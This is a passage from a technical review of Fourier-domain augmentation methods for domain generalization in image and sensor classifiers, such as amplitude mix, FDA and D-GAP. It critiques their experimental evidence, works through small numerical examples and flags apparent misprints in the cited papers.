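| Cartoon | −11.5 | +0.3 | −4.1 | +18.6 |
| Sketch | +10.7 | +14.6 | +21.3 | −1.1 |

Phase-only training did better in 11 of the 16 cases. Four of the 16 cases test a network on its own training domain, and phase-only images helped in just one of these, art. They helped in ten of the 12 transfers to a different domain. This is the best evidence for the Fourier form of premise 1.

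Most of the benefit depends on sketches, though. Accuracy rises by an average of 13.9 points over the six transfers to or from sketches, but falls by an average of 0.6 points over the six among photographs, art and cartoons. A sketch is already close to an edge map, so turning the other images into edge maps makes them look like sketches. The experiment shows that this helps when sketches are the source or the target, but it is much weaker evidence that phase stays the same between any two domains.

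Both losses in transfer came when networks trained on art or cartoons classified photographs. Xu and colleagues suspect that good accuracy on photographs also requires amplitude, so their method perturbs the amplitude instead of removing it. The network trained on sketches, however, gained 10.7 points on photographs. It had never learned to use colour or shading, so removing them did little harm.

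Setting all amplitudes to the same value removes whatever the individual amplitudes revealed about an image, but it also strengthens high frequencies, and therefore edges, in every image. Either effect could explain the gains. Xu and colleagues don't report either of two controls that would separate them. The first would give every image the average amplitudes of the whole dataset, as Oppenheim and Lim did to make their phase-only pictures look more natural. This would remove the individual amplitudes without boosting edges. The second would apply the same sharpening filter to every image, which would boost edges but keep the individual differences in amplitude.

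Training on amplitude alone lowered accuracy in 15 of the 16 cases and raised it by 1.4 points in the other, from cartoons to sketches. Xu and colleagues conclude that amplitude contains hardly any meaningful information about the class, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their results support. Within the same domain, amplitude-only networks scored 14 to 22 points lower than networks trained on original images. Guessing among seven equally common classes gives 14% accuracy, so if the amplitude-only networks were just guessing, the networks trained on original images scored only 28% to 36%. They probably scored higher, which would mean that the amplitudes helped to identify the class.

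An amplitude-only image is also an awkward input for such a network. It is bright in a small region near one point and dark elsewhere, so small differences between amplitudes are hard to detect. A network that received the amplitudes as a plain list might use them better.

### Scene categories and amplitude

The amplitudes of an image show how much of it consists of horizontal, vertical or slanted detail, and how fine that detail is, but not where it is. For example, a photograph of a coast has strong horizontal structure, and one of a street with tall buildings has strong vertical structure. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, report that a model by Oliva and Torralba used only amplitudes to sort images into eight categories, including forest, highway and coast. It was right 86% of the time,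 compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding information about location raised its accuracy to only 92%.

For these classes, amplitude contains most of the information needed to classify an image. At least some of that information is about content, since tall buildings have vertical lines in any medium. But the result comes from one collection of images, so it does not show that a classifier based on amplitude would also work on drawings.

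People make much less use of this information. Loschky and Larson showed 160 students images from the same collection for 24 milliseconds each, some with randomized phases. After each image, a category name appeared and the students had to say whether it matched. Sensitivity was measured on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Fully randomizing the phases lowered sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.62 when the names were the eight categories, and from 0.97 to 0.53 when they were just "natural" and "man-made". The students tended to call the scrambled images natural. For one tall building, 15 of 16 did so, perhaps because an image without sharp edges looks like vegetation or clouds.

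Loschky and Larson found that students could still reliably tell apart only two of the 28 pairs of categories in both directions: tall buildings and coasts, and tall buildings and open country. Both pair a vertical scene with a horizontal one. This contrast also explains an earlier result from Guyader and colleagues, who used beaches and cities as their two categories. People in their experiment recognized a scene 15 to 18 milliseconds faster after a brief glimpse of a matching amplitude-only image. *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum* likewise suggests that amplitude may speed up recognition of the broad type of scene.

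An amplitude-only image that looks meaningless to people may still contain information about the class. This matters for domain generalization because a model trained with ERM may learn cues in the image that people cannot see.

### Two kinds of stripes

A simple case shows how badly premise 1 can fail. Suppose each image is a row of 64 pixels with smooth stripes, and a classifier has to tell rows with four stripes from rows with eight. The stripes can start anywhere. The brightness is

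$$x(h)=1+\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kh}{64}+\varphi\Big)$$

where $k$ is 4 for one class and 8 for the other, and $\varphi$ is a random starting angle. Leaving aside the mirrored half of the transform, there are only two nonzero amplitudes, 64 at frequency 0 and 32 at frequency $k$. A classifier that sees the amplitudes only has to check whether the second peak is at 4 or at 8, and it will always be right.

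The phase at frequency $k$ is $\varphi$, which determines where the stripes begin but not their spacing. At the other frequencies the amplitude is zero, so the phase is undefined. Adding a little independent Gaussian noise to each pixel gives it a value. Then, in both classes, each wave's phase is equally likely to be any angle and is independent of the other phases. (The constant term and the fastest wave have only two possible phases, which also carry no information about the class.) A classifier that uses only the phases therefore can't do better than random guessing, however much data it trains on.

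When the task is to count the stripes in a row, the amplitude contains all of the content, and the phase contains only the stripes' position, which should not affect the label. If a row with four stripes receives the amplitudes of a row with eight, it becomes a row with eight stripes. Amplitude mix at full strength would therefore train the network to label a row with eight stripes as four.

Stripes with hard edges are a milder case. A hard edge needs additional waves, at 12, 20 and 28 cycles for the four-stripe class, with phases that make the waves line up at each edge. The frequencies of these aligned waves differ between the classes, so the phase contains some information about the spacing. An image's phase would therefore retain some information about a zebra's stripes, but it could lose a soft, regular texture. The steady vowel is a natural example of the same problem, as is any task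 in which the label depends on how often something repeats.

### Which part changes between domains

So far the evidence concerns where the label is. Premise 1 also requires that the differences between domains are mainly in the amplitude. Saito and Hotta tested this with a measure they call Domain Independence. They took 300 images from GTA5, a set of street scenes from a video game, and 300 from ImageNet, and passed them all through a pretrained network whose weights they kept fixed. For each of the 600 images, they looked for the one with the most similar features. If $M$ images have their nearest neighbour in the other dataset and $N$ have it in their own, then

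$$\mathrm{DI}=\frac{M}{M+N}$$

A value near 0.5 means that the datasets are thoroughly mixed, and a value near 0 means that the network's features separate them. The value was 0.19 for amplitude-only images and 0.10 for phase-only images, so about 114 of the 600 amplitude-only images and about 60 of the 600 phase-only images had their nearest neighbour in the other dataset. Saito and Hotta conclude that phase also contains domain-specific information, and their method alters both amplitude and phase.

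The comparison does not show that phase contains style, because the two datasets also differ in content. GTA5 shows roads, cars and buildings, while ImageNet shows all kinds of objects. Even if phase contained only content, the neighbours of phase-only street scenes would mostly be other street scenes, and the score would be low. The score also rises when images become harder to tell apart for any reason. If the network could extract nothing from amplitude-only images, their neighbours would be random and the score would be about 0.5.

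The same problem affects Saito and Hotta's second experiment, where they removed larger and larger boxes of low frequencies from the images. The score rose until their size setting reached 0.4 and then levelled off. They take this to mean that domain-specific information lies within that range. But by their formula, a box of that size covers 80% of the spectrum in each direction, or 64% of all the waves, so removing it also removes a lot of content along with the style. A fairer test would compare the same scenes in two styles, such as the same streets by day and by night.

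Phase must still contain some style, because phase-only images preserve edges, and the black outlines of a cartoon and the hatching of a sketch are edges.

Studies of motion sensor recordings disagree on whether amplitude or phase differs more between domains. In *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared readings from two people walking and found similar phases but very different amplitudes. In *GenHAR*, a study of activity recognition for delivery couriers, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They calculated the earth mover's distance (the Wasserstein distance, which ADA also uses) between two domains. For one accelerometer channel, the distance was 0.003 for amplitude, 0.033 for phase and 0.015 for the raw signal.

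Neither comparison is strong evidence. Lu and colleagues judged by eye from one recording per person. Hong and colleagues' distances depend on units, because multiplying all the amplitudes by ten would multiply the distance between them by ten, and angles and accelerations share no natural scale. GenHAR is also 9.97% more accurate on average than the best competing method, but its network design contributes to that result too.

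Amplitude should be more stable than phase in this task because a recording can start at any point in a person's stride. Starting it a quarter of a stride later turns the phase of the main wave by 90 degrees but leaves its amplitude nearly unchanged, as in the row of four pixels. The rhythm of the steps, which helps to distinguish walking from standing still, appears as a peak in the amplitude. This is supported by a figure from Lu and colleagues, where the rhythm of walking disappeared when they rebuilt the signals from their phases and a shared amplitude. They therefore add other features to the phase. GenHAR discards the phase and keeps only the amplitude, which amplitude mix treats as style.

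## Mixing amplitudes between training images

The idea behind amplitude mix comes from domain adaptation, where target images are available and a method can copy their amplitudes. Xu and colleagues had no target images, so they mixed the amplitudes of training images with each other.

### Borrowing amplitudes from the target

Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA* (short for Fourier Domain Adaptation), trained a network on street scenes from the video game GTA5, in which every pixel has a class label, and tested it on photographs of real streets. For each game image $x^s$, their method picks a random street photograph $x^t$ and computes

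$$x^{s\to t}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[M_r\,A(x^t)+(1-M_r)\,A(x^s)\big]\,e^{iP(x^s)}\Big)$$

Here $A$ and $P$ are amplitude and phase, and the mask $M_r$ is 1 in a box around the lowest frequencies and 0 elsewhere. The new image has the photograph's amplitudes inside the box. Its other amplitudes, all its phases and its labels come from the game image. Yang and Soatto reason that the camera and the light strongly affect the amplitudes but don't change whether something is a car.

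The box extends from $-r$ to $r$ times the image size along each axis, so $r=0.15$ covers 30% of the spectrum's width and height, or 9% of all waves. Larger boxes made the game images look more like the photographs but added visible artefacts, so Yang and Soatto kept $r$ at or below 0.15. Networks trained with $r$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 performed about equally well overall, but each was best on different classes. Averaging their predictions improved on the best single network by 3.9%.

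In domain generalization, the target-domain image $x^t$ is not available before the test, so Xu and colleagues take the second image from the source domains too. Yang and Soatto move the training images towards a known target, whereas exchanging amplitudes among photographs, paintings and cartoons can only make amplitude a less reliable cue for the label, without steering the images towards an unseen domain such as sketches.

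### Amplitude swap and amplitude mix

The simplest version is amplitude swap, in which two source images exchange amplitudes inside a central box. Xu and colleagues see a problem with any size of box. A small one leaves the middle and high frequencies untouched, so the network can still overfit to their amplitudes, while a swap of the whole spectrum may change the images too drastically for the network to learn from them. Amplitude mix instead changes every frequency, by a random amount:

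1. Draw an image $x$ and a partner $z$ from the pooled source data. They may differ in domain, class or both.
2. Transform each colour channel of both images and separate amplitude from phase.
3. Draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and $\eta$, and compute $\hat A=(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda A(z)$.
4. Combine $\hat A$ with the phase of $x$ and invert the transform, which gives $x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\hat A\,e^{iP(x)}\big)$. Give $x'$ the label of $x$.
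5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the roles reversed, so that $z$ also gets an altered version.

The setting $\eta$ controls the strength of the mixing. With $\eta=1$, the partner image contributes half of the amplitude on average and sometimes nearly all of it. With $\eta=0.2$, it never contributes more than a fifth.

The paper prints the exponent in step 4 with a minus sign, which contradicts its definition of phase. If $P$ is the angle of the complex number $F$, then $F=A\,e^{iP}$. Reversing the sign of every phase rotates the image by 180 degrees. For example, the row 2, 4, 2, 0 from the previous section would become 2, 0, 2, 4 even with $\lambda=0$. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. *D-GAP* (2025), which describes a later variant, repeats it, but *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization* (Xu and Tian, 2023) has a plus sign.

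### Two rows of four pixels

Let $x$ be the row 4, 2, 0, 2, which is brightest at the first pixel, and let its partner $z$ be 1, 9, 17, 9, which is brightest at the third. Their transforms are

$$F_x=(8,\;4,\;0,\;4),\qquad F_z=(36,\,-16,\;0,\,-16)$$

The amplitudes of $z$ are 36, 16, 0 and 16. The minus signs are a phase of 180 degrees, because its peak is half a cycle away from that of $x$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixed amplitudes are 22, 10, 0 and 10. All the phases of $x$ are zero, so the inverse transform gives

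$$x'(h)=\tfrac14\big(22+20\cos(\pi h/2)\big)=(10.5,\;5.5,\;0.5,\;5.5)$$

The new row takes some of its brightness and contrast from $z$ but still peaks where $x$ does. Its average brightness is 5.5, halfway between 2 and 9, and its wave height is 5, halfway between 2 and 8. Averaging the two rows pixel by pixel would have given 2.5, 5.5, 8.5, 5.5, which has the same average brightness but peaks where $z$ does.

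There is also a simpler way to compute $x'$. The phase does not change and the inverse transform is linear, so

$$x'=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda s,\qquad s=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A(z)\,e^{iP(x)}\big)$$

where $s$ is the full swap. In the example, $s$ is 17, 9, 1, 9, and averaging it with $x$ gives the same result as before. Amplitude mix is therefore a cross-fade between the original image and its fully swapped version. At $\lambda=0.3$, 70% of every pixel is still the original, including whatever style the original had.

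### The full method

The full method is called FACT, for Fourier Augmented Co-Teacher. It adds the teacher and the two-way consistency loss introduced with the benchmarks. After each update, the teacher's weights become $m$ times their old value plus $1-m$ times the network's current weights. With $m=0.9995$, they are roughly an average over the last 2,000 updates. For one image, FACT minimizes

$$\ell(h(x),y)+\ell(h(x'),y)+\beta\Big[D\big(h_\tau(x'),\bar h_\tau(x)\big)+D\big(h_\tau(x),\bar h_\tau(x')\big)\Big]$$

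Here $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $h_\tau$ and $\bar h_\tau$ are the network's and the teacher's predictions after dividing all class scores by a temperature $\tau$. Gradient descent on this loss updates the network but not the teacher.

Xu and colleagues use a temperature $\tau$ of 10. If the score for "horse" is 5 higher than the score for "giraffe", the network would normally assign "horse" about 148 times the probability of "giraffe". Dividing the scores by 10 reduces this ratio to 1.65, so the loss compares the probabilities of all the classes, not just the highest-scoring one. A high temperature also shrinks the divergence, roughly in proportion to $1/\tau^2$, so the weight $\beta$, which is 2 on PACS and Digits-DG and 200 on Office-Home, is less extreme than it looks.

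### Gains over ordinary training

The table shows leave-one-domain-out accuracy on PACS with a pretrained ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. Each column names the held-out domain.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.63 | 76.77 | 95.85 | 69.50 | 79.94 |
| Partial swap | 82.00 | 76.19 | 93.89 | 77.27 | 82.34 |
| Full swap | 83.50 | 76.07 | 94.49 | 77.13 | 82.80 |
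| Amplitude mix | 83.90 | 76.95 | 95.55 | 77.36 | 83.44 |
| Teacher and consistency loss, no mixing | 82.68 | 78.06 | 95.35 | 74.76 | 82.71 |
| FACT | 85.37 | 78.38 | 95.15 | 79.15 | 84.51 |

FACT's average gain over ERM is 4.6 points, nearly all of it from two domains. Accuracy rises by 9.7 points on sketches and 7.7 on art, but by only 1.6 on cartoons, and it falls by 0.7 on photographs. The paper's text gives gains of 11.4 points on sketches and 3.5 on cartoons, which do not match its table. With the larger ResNet-50, average accuracy rises from 84.1% to 88.2%, and the gains are more even, at 7.7 points on sketches, 4.8 on cartoons and 4.7 on art. Accuracy on photographs also falls with this network, by 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues again suspect that recognizing photographs requires some of the information in the amplitude. Pretraining on ImageNet also left little room for improvement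 on photographs.

On Digits-DG, FACT scores 81.5 and ERM 73.7. The largest gains are on SYN, from 78.6 to 90.3, and on SVHN, from 61.7 to 72.4. The ERM figures come from Zhou and colleagues' earlier paper, so implementation differences could explain part of the gap.

The gain on Office-Home is smaller, from 64.72 to 66.56, and it required cutting $\eta$ from 1 to 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, FACT scored 64.56, slightly less than ERM. Xu and colleagues explain that the domains of Office-Home differ less, so strong mixing over-regularizes the network. Another possible reason is that colour and texture are more useful for identifying Office-Home's 65 classes of everyday objects than the seven classes of PACS.

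The best $\eta$ depends on the task and the target. Xu and colleagues report how accuracy on the held-out domains varies with $\eta$ and $\beta$. On both benchmarks they used the values with the highest accuracy, but they do not explain how they chose them. If choosing them using source-domain images would have led to different values, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

### How much of the gain comes from mixing

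In the PACS table, mixing alone adds 3.5 points and the consistency loss alone adds 2.8, but together they add 4.6 instead of 6.3. Mixing therefore adds only 1.8 points to a network that already has the consistency loss. On Office-Home, mixing adds 0.5 points without the consistency loss and 0.8 with it, so most of the gain there comes from the teacher and the consistency loss.

The consistency loss can help without mixing because the two versions of each image still differ. Every method in these experiments randomly crops, flips and jitters the colours of its training images, so the loss penalizes different predictions for two such variants of the same image. Amplitude mix therefore improves results even when the training images already vary randomly in brightness and contrast.

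A partial swap, which takes only the low-frequency amplitudes from another image, did not improve the PACS score when added to the consistency loss. The combination scored 82.67, compared with 82.71 for the consistency loss without any amplitude change. The partial swap did work for Yang and Soatto, whose second image came from the target domain.

Some of the 3.5 points may come from larger batches. FACT draws a partner for each image in the nominal batch and alters both, so it processes four images for every one in that batch. Xu and colleagues do not report an ERM run with the same number of images per update, or one with two ordinary variants of each image and no consistency loss.

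Amplitude jitter is a simpler alternative to mixing that needs no partner image. It multiplies each amplitude by $1+n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise. Without the consistency loss, jitter with a standard deviation of 0.7 averaged 83.40 on PACS and amplitude mix averaged 83.44, but jitter was 2.9 points better on sketches and 3.2 points worse on art. With the consistency loss, jitter reached 84.03 at best, half a point below FACT.

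Jitter also changes the phase of some waves. With a standard deviation of 0.7, about 8% of the factors are negative, and a negative factor shifts the wave by half a cycle. Some of the benefit on sketches could come from these phase shifts.

Xu and colleagues also varied where the partner images came from. FACT averaged 84.31 with partners from the same domain, 84.17 with partners from other domains and 84.51 with partners from any domain. Partners from other domains should have been clearly better if amplitude mix worked by giving photographs the style of cartoons. Making the amplitudes unreliable seems to matter more than which amplitudes replace them. This supports the fourth premise, that the network comes to rely on content, more than the third, that the mixed images cover the shifts the network will encounter.

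### Mixing within a single source

If partners from the same domain work just as well, amplitude mix should also suit single-source training. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FOUND* on object detection, where a network finds and names the cars, people and other objects in a street scene. They trained on 19,395 images taken on clear days and tested on images taken in other weather and light. The scores are mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections.

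| Training | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 51.3 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| All images mixed | 51.7 | 35.9 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 33.2 | 35.0 |
| All images mixed, feature loss | 52.2 | 36.0 | 33.4 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| Half of the images mixed, feature loss | 53.5 | 39.1 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 37.5 |

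The feature loss pulls the features of objects in the same class together. Mixing every image helped in the rain but lowered performance by 5.3 points in fog, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a loss of structure in the features. The drop in fog is surprising if amplitude represents style, because fog mainly lowers a scene's contrast. One possible reason is that images taken on clear days contain no foggy amplitudes to mix in.

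A more basic explanation for the poor average is that mixing every image removes the originals from training, whereas FACT always trains on both the original and the mixed image. When Wang and colleagues mixed each image with a probability of one half, originals returned to training and the average rose by 2.5 points. They did not test this setting without the feature loss, but that loss had made no difference to the average when every image was mixed. The poor average is therefore evidence against training on mixed images alone, and it does not contradict FACT's gains.

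### Artefacts and clipping

A full swap multiplies each wave of $x$ by the ratio $A(z)/A(x)$ without shifting it. This ratio varies irregularly from one frequency to the next, whereas a change of contrast would multiply every wave except the constant one by the same factor. If $z$ shows a picket fence, its amplitudes have a sharp peak at the frequency that matches the spacing of the slats. The swapped image can then have faint stripes with that spacing across the whole image, including the sky. The cross-fade makes such artefacts fainter but does not remove them.

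*Feather-Light Fourier Domain Adaptation in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022) states that swapping parts of the spectrum "inevitably leads to artefacts". It therefore chooses partner scans whose content closely resembles that of the scan it alters, to keep the ratio closer to 1. *Language-Driven Dual Style Mixing for Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection* (2025) goes further by pairing each image with a generated version of itself in another style. Both images then contain the same object, and the generator can supply styles that the source data lack.

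Mixing can also produce invalid pixel values. Let $x$ be the row 0, 8, 8, 8 (a dark dot on a bright background) and let $z$ be 8, 0, 0, 0 (a bright dot on a dark background). The transform of $x$ is 24, $-8$, $-8$, $-8$, and all four amplitudes of $z$ are 8. With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixed row is $-2$, 6, 6, 6, so the first pixel is below 0, the value for black. In this example, the first pixel is $-4\lambda$ for any $\lambda$.

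The usual repair is to replace values outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value, which is called clipping. Clipping turns the row into 0, 6, 6, 6. Its amplitudes are 18, 6, 6 and 6 instead of the intended 16, 8, 8 and 8, so the row is brighter and has less contrast than it should. In a real image, clipping usually changes the phases as well, so amplitude mix preserves phase only approximately. Sketches are probably the most affected, because most of their pixels are already white and any increase takes them out of range. Xu and colleagues do not discuss clipping, so it is unclear how many pixels it affects on PACS.

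### Other mixing rules

Some later methods extend amplitude mix. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) also blends the pixels of the two images to add detail that changing the amplitude cannot supply, but the partner's shapes are then no longer guaranteed to stay out of the image. *D-GAP* also blends pixels, and it replaces the single random $\lambda$ with a separate weight for each frequency, based on how sensitive the model is to that frequency.

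Xu and Tian choose what to mix by comparing the two images' domains and classes. If both images come from the same domain, their method mixes only the phases, on the grounds that the amplitudes are already similar. If the domains differ but the class is the same, it mixes both phases and amplitudes. If domain and class both differ, it mixes only the amplitudes, because changing everything at once would make the image too hard to learn from.

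Mixing phases in this way is flawed because phases are angles. For example, the average of 170 and $-170$ degrees is 0, although both phases are nearly half a cycle from 0. The formulas also give the partner's label the larger weight when the partner contributes least to the image, which is presumably another misprint.

With a ResNet-50, their method averages 88.55 on PACS, compared with the 87.88 they report for FACT. On Office-Home, their method scores 66.75 and FACT scores 66.56. On PACS, changing any one of their choices lowers the average by 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the exact rule matters little. The smallest drop came from no longer mixing amplitudes of same-class images from different domains. One would expect those pairs to matter most, since they show the same kind of object in two styles.

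Saleh (2025), in *Frequency Domain Image Augmentation for Domain Generalized Image Classification*, multiplies the amplitudes instead of averaging them. The method, called APA, takes two images of the same class from different domains and computes

$$\hat A=\sqrt{A(x)\,A(z)}$$

leaving aside a tiny constant for numerical stability. Each image then keeps its own phase. For the rows 4, 2, 0, 2 and 1, 9, 17, 9, the new amplitudes are about 17, 8, 0 and 8, and the altered $x$ is about 8.2, 4.2, 0.2, 4.2. This is darker than the result of amplitude mix, because the geometric mean lies closer to the smaller of two numbers. There is no $\lambda$, so the strength is fixed.

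Without the square root, the images come out blurred. Amplitudes fall with frequency in both images, so their product falls about twice as steeply on a logarithmic scale, and a steeper fall makes an image look blurred. The square root restores the normal slope. This explains the blur better than Saleh's account, in which many high-frequency amplitudes are below 1 and taking the root enlarges them, because whether an amplitude is below 1 depends on the scale of the pixel values.

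With a ResNet-50, APA raised accuracy from 84.5 to 85.7 on PACS and from 77.5 to 80.3 on VLCS. Saleh applies APA in 20 of every 200 training steps. Accuracy on PACS was 85.7 when those were the last 20 steps of each block, but 83.3 when they were the first 20, which is below ERM's 84.5. Saleh argues that the network should see clean images before altered ones. But the blocks repeat without a gap, so the two schedules are the same pattern with different starting points. The 2.4-point difference, which is twice APA's gain over ERM on PACS, must therefore come from the first few hundred steps, from when training stops or the model is evaluated, or from chance.

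Saleh also proposes a "boosted" version that multiplies in the amplitude of an attention map, which is bright where a transformer network focuses, and takes the cube root. It raised accuracy on PACS by 1.3 points with one transformer and 0.8 with another. The stated aim is to strengthen the regions that matter for the class, but the method discards the map's phase, which encodes where those regions are. An attention map that highlights a dog's ear has the same amplitudes as one with an equally bright spot of the same shape in the background, so something else must explain the gain.

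## Adversarial changes to amplitude or phase

Amplitude mix draws its mixing weight at random, regardless of what the network has learned. A loss gradient can show which frequencies the network currently relies on, so several later methods use it to select which parts of the spectrum to change. Most change the amplitude and preserve the phase, as amplitude mix does, but PhaseAT does the opposite.

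### The frequencies of adversarial and style changes

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *FFM*, compared how two earlier methods, ADA and L2D, change CIFAR-10 images. They subtracted each original from its altered version and averaged the amplitudes of the differences over the training set. ADA mostly changed high frequencies, while L2D, which trains a network to produce images in new styles, mostly changed low frequencies.

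As expected, ADA's changes look like fine grain, because it adjusts every pixel separately. The result for L2D is harder to interpret because the comparison measures absolute change. A change of contrast scales all waves except the constant one by the same factor, but the difference would still appear mostly at low frequencies, where a typical photograph has most of its amplitude. The figure therefore does not rule out style at high frequencies.

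Wang and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of change are complementary and built a method, also called FFM, that makes both. One network adds a learned change to the whole Fourier transform, including phase, and another changes only the amplitude. Learned masks select the frequencies that each network changes. Both networks train to push apart the features of images from the same class, while the classifier trains to bring those features together and predict the right label. The table shows accuracy at the strongest level of corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

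| Method | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 | 56.2 |
| ME-ADA | 58.7 | 60.1 | 23.9 | 69.2 |
| L2D | 74.8 | 69.2 | 48.2 | 69.1 |
| FFM | 80.9 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 |

As in its original tests, ME-ADA helps with noise but not with fog or contrast, which is consistent with the high-frequency changes it makes. But L2D also beats it on Gaussian noise, a high-frequency corruption, so the frequencies a method changes do not reliably predict which corruptions it helps with.

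With one source domain on PACS, FFM averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for ERM. FFM's accuracy fell to 67.1% without the style network, 68.7% without the noise network and 69.2% with fixed frequency bands. Wang and colleagues suggest that style matters most here because the PACS domains differ mainly in style.

### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a set of frequencies that a network uses, instead of the object, to recognize a class. For example, if the horses in the training photos often stand in front of a picket fence, a network may predict "horse" whenever the amplitude is high at the frequency of the slats. In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) try to prevent such shortcuts by changing the amplitudes that the network relies on most.

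Their theoretical argument comes from Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, who studied how linear convolutional networks learn. Average the images of each class, and let $\phi^\alpha$ be one of the main patterns in which these averages differ, with strength $s_\alpha$. If $\hat r_j$ and $\hat\phi^\alpha_j$ are the Fourier coefficients of a convolution kernel and of the pattern at frequency $j$, then

$$\frac{d|\hat r_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|\hat r_j|^2\,|\hat\phi^\alpha_j|\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha)$$

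where $c$ is a constant and $a_\alpha$ measures how much of the pattern the network has learned. The kernel's response to a frequency grows in proportion to its current size and to the strength of that frequency in the data. Growth stops once $a_\alpha$ reaches $s_\alpha$.

This rule amplifies small differences in the data. Suppose one frequency is twice as strong as another, so their responses grow at rates of 1 and 0.5, and both responses start at 0.01. If the rates stay constant, the responses reach about 1 and 0.1 at time 4.6. If learning stops then, a twofold difference in the data has become a tenfold difference in the kernel. He et al. infer that changing the dominant frequencies during training will change what the network learns.

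The theory covers only part of the problem, because a linear network can learn only from differences between the class averages. In the earlier example of rows with four or eight stripes, the stripes start at random positions, so both averages are flat. The equation therefore predicts that the network learns nothing about the stripes, although the amplitudes alone identify the class. The same is true of many textures, including the picket fence if its position varies. The equation also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a useful frequency, since both can be dominant.

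He and colleagues propose two modules. Adversarial amplitude uncertainty augmentation (AAUA) changes the low frequencies in four steps:

1. Choose a box around the lowest frequencies, with a random size of up to half the spectrum's width and height.
2. For each colour channel, compute the mean and variance of the amplitudes in the box, and measure how much these two numbers vary between the images in the batch.
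3. Move the mean and variance in the direction that raises the loss, for five steps of one standard deviation each.
4. Rescale the amplitudes in the box to the new mean and variance, and rebuild the image with its original phase.

The search adjusts only two numbers per channel, so it can't create a separate noise pattern for each image as ADA does. However, the formula allows the new amplitudes to be negative, so AAUA may also change some phases, as amplitude jitter does.

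Training on these images could make the network rely on high frequencies instead. Adversarial amplitude dropout (AAD) is meant to prevent this. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every amplitude, rescales the gradients to between 0 and 1, and uses the results as the probabilities of setting each amplitude to zero. (The printed rescaling subtracts the largest gradient instead of the smallest, which would never remove anything, so it is presumably a misprint.)

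On PACS with a single source, AAUA alone averaged 65.5, AAD alone 63.3 and both together 66.4. Adding a consistency loss raised the combined average to 67.9. He and colleagues did not test either module with random changes instead of adversarial ones, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributes. FFM averaged 70.4, but this is difficult to compare with their results because He and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.1 for ERM, while Wang and colleagues report 60.7.

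He and colleagues also tried to measure the shortcuts directly. They filtered test images from ten ImageNet classes to keep only the dominant frequencies of each class, which badly damages the objects. A network that still recognizes the class, or assigns other images to it, is probably using those frequencies as a shortcut.

| Training | Correctly recognized | Wrongly assigned to the class |
|---|---|---|
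| Ordinary | 0.286 | 0.041 |
| Style augmentation | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| FACT | 0.274 | 0.048 |
| AAUA only | 0.265 | 0.068 |
| AAD only | 0.280 | 0.083 |
| AAUA and AAD | 0.212 | 0.030 |

Only the combination clearly lowers both numbers. He and colleagues conclude that earlier augmentation methods make networks use more shortcuts, but the two measures conflict, since every method in the table lowers the share of correct recognitions. AAD alone doubles the rate of wrong assignments, yet on PACS it scored 17 points above the ERM figure in the same paper. Either this measure is a poor guide to how well a network generalizes, or a network can generalize much better while still relying on shortcuts. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's robustness is still untested.

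### Mixing the most sensitive frequencies

*D-GAP* replaces the sensitive amplitudes with those of another image instead of removing them. Let $x$ be the image to alter and $z$ its partner. The method computes

$$G=\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A(x)}\right|,\qquad D=\mathrm{clip}\big(\sigma(\tilde G)\big),\qquad \hat A=(1-D)\,A(x)+D\,A(z)$$

separately for each frequency in a central box half as wide and half as high as the spectrum. $\tilde G$ is $G$ after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and clipping keeps the weights $D$ within a chosen range. Before clipping, a frequency of average sensitivity gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation more sensitive gets 0.73.

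The method then restores fine detail by blending in pixels. It averages $x$ with its partner $z$, giving $z$ weight $\lambda_1$, then averages this pixel blend with the frequency-mixed image, giving the blend weight $\lambda_2$. The partner's own pixels therefore have a total weight of $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, or 16% if both weights are 0.4.

D-GAP is a domain adaptation method because it mixes images with unlabelled ones from the target domain. Its average on PACS is 89.0, compared with 87.9 for FACT, but this is not evidence that it would do better on an unseen domain. Its ablation is more useful, since every version that mixes images has access to the target domain. The datasets contain wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue slides that may show a tumour (Camelyon17), bird recordings and galaxies. The wildlife and bird scores are F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and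 the tumour and galaxy scores are accuracies.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Frequency mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Both, with a fixed low-frequency mask | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
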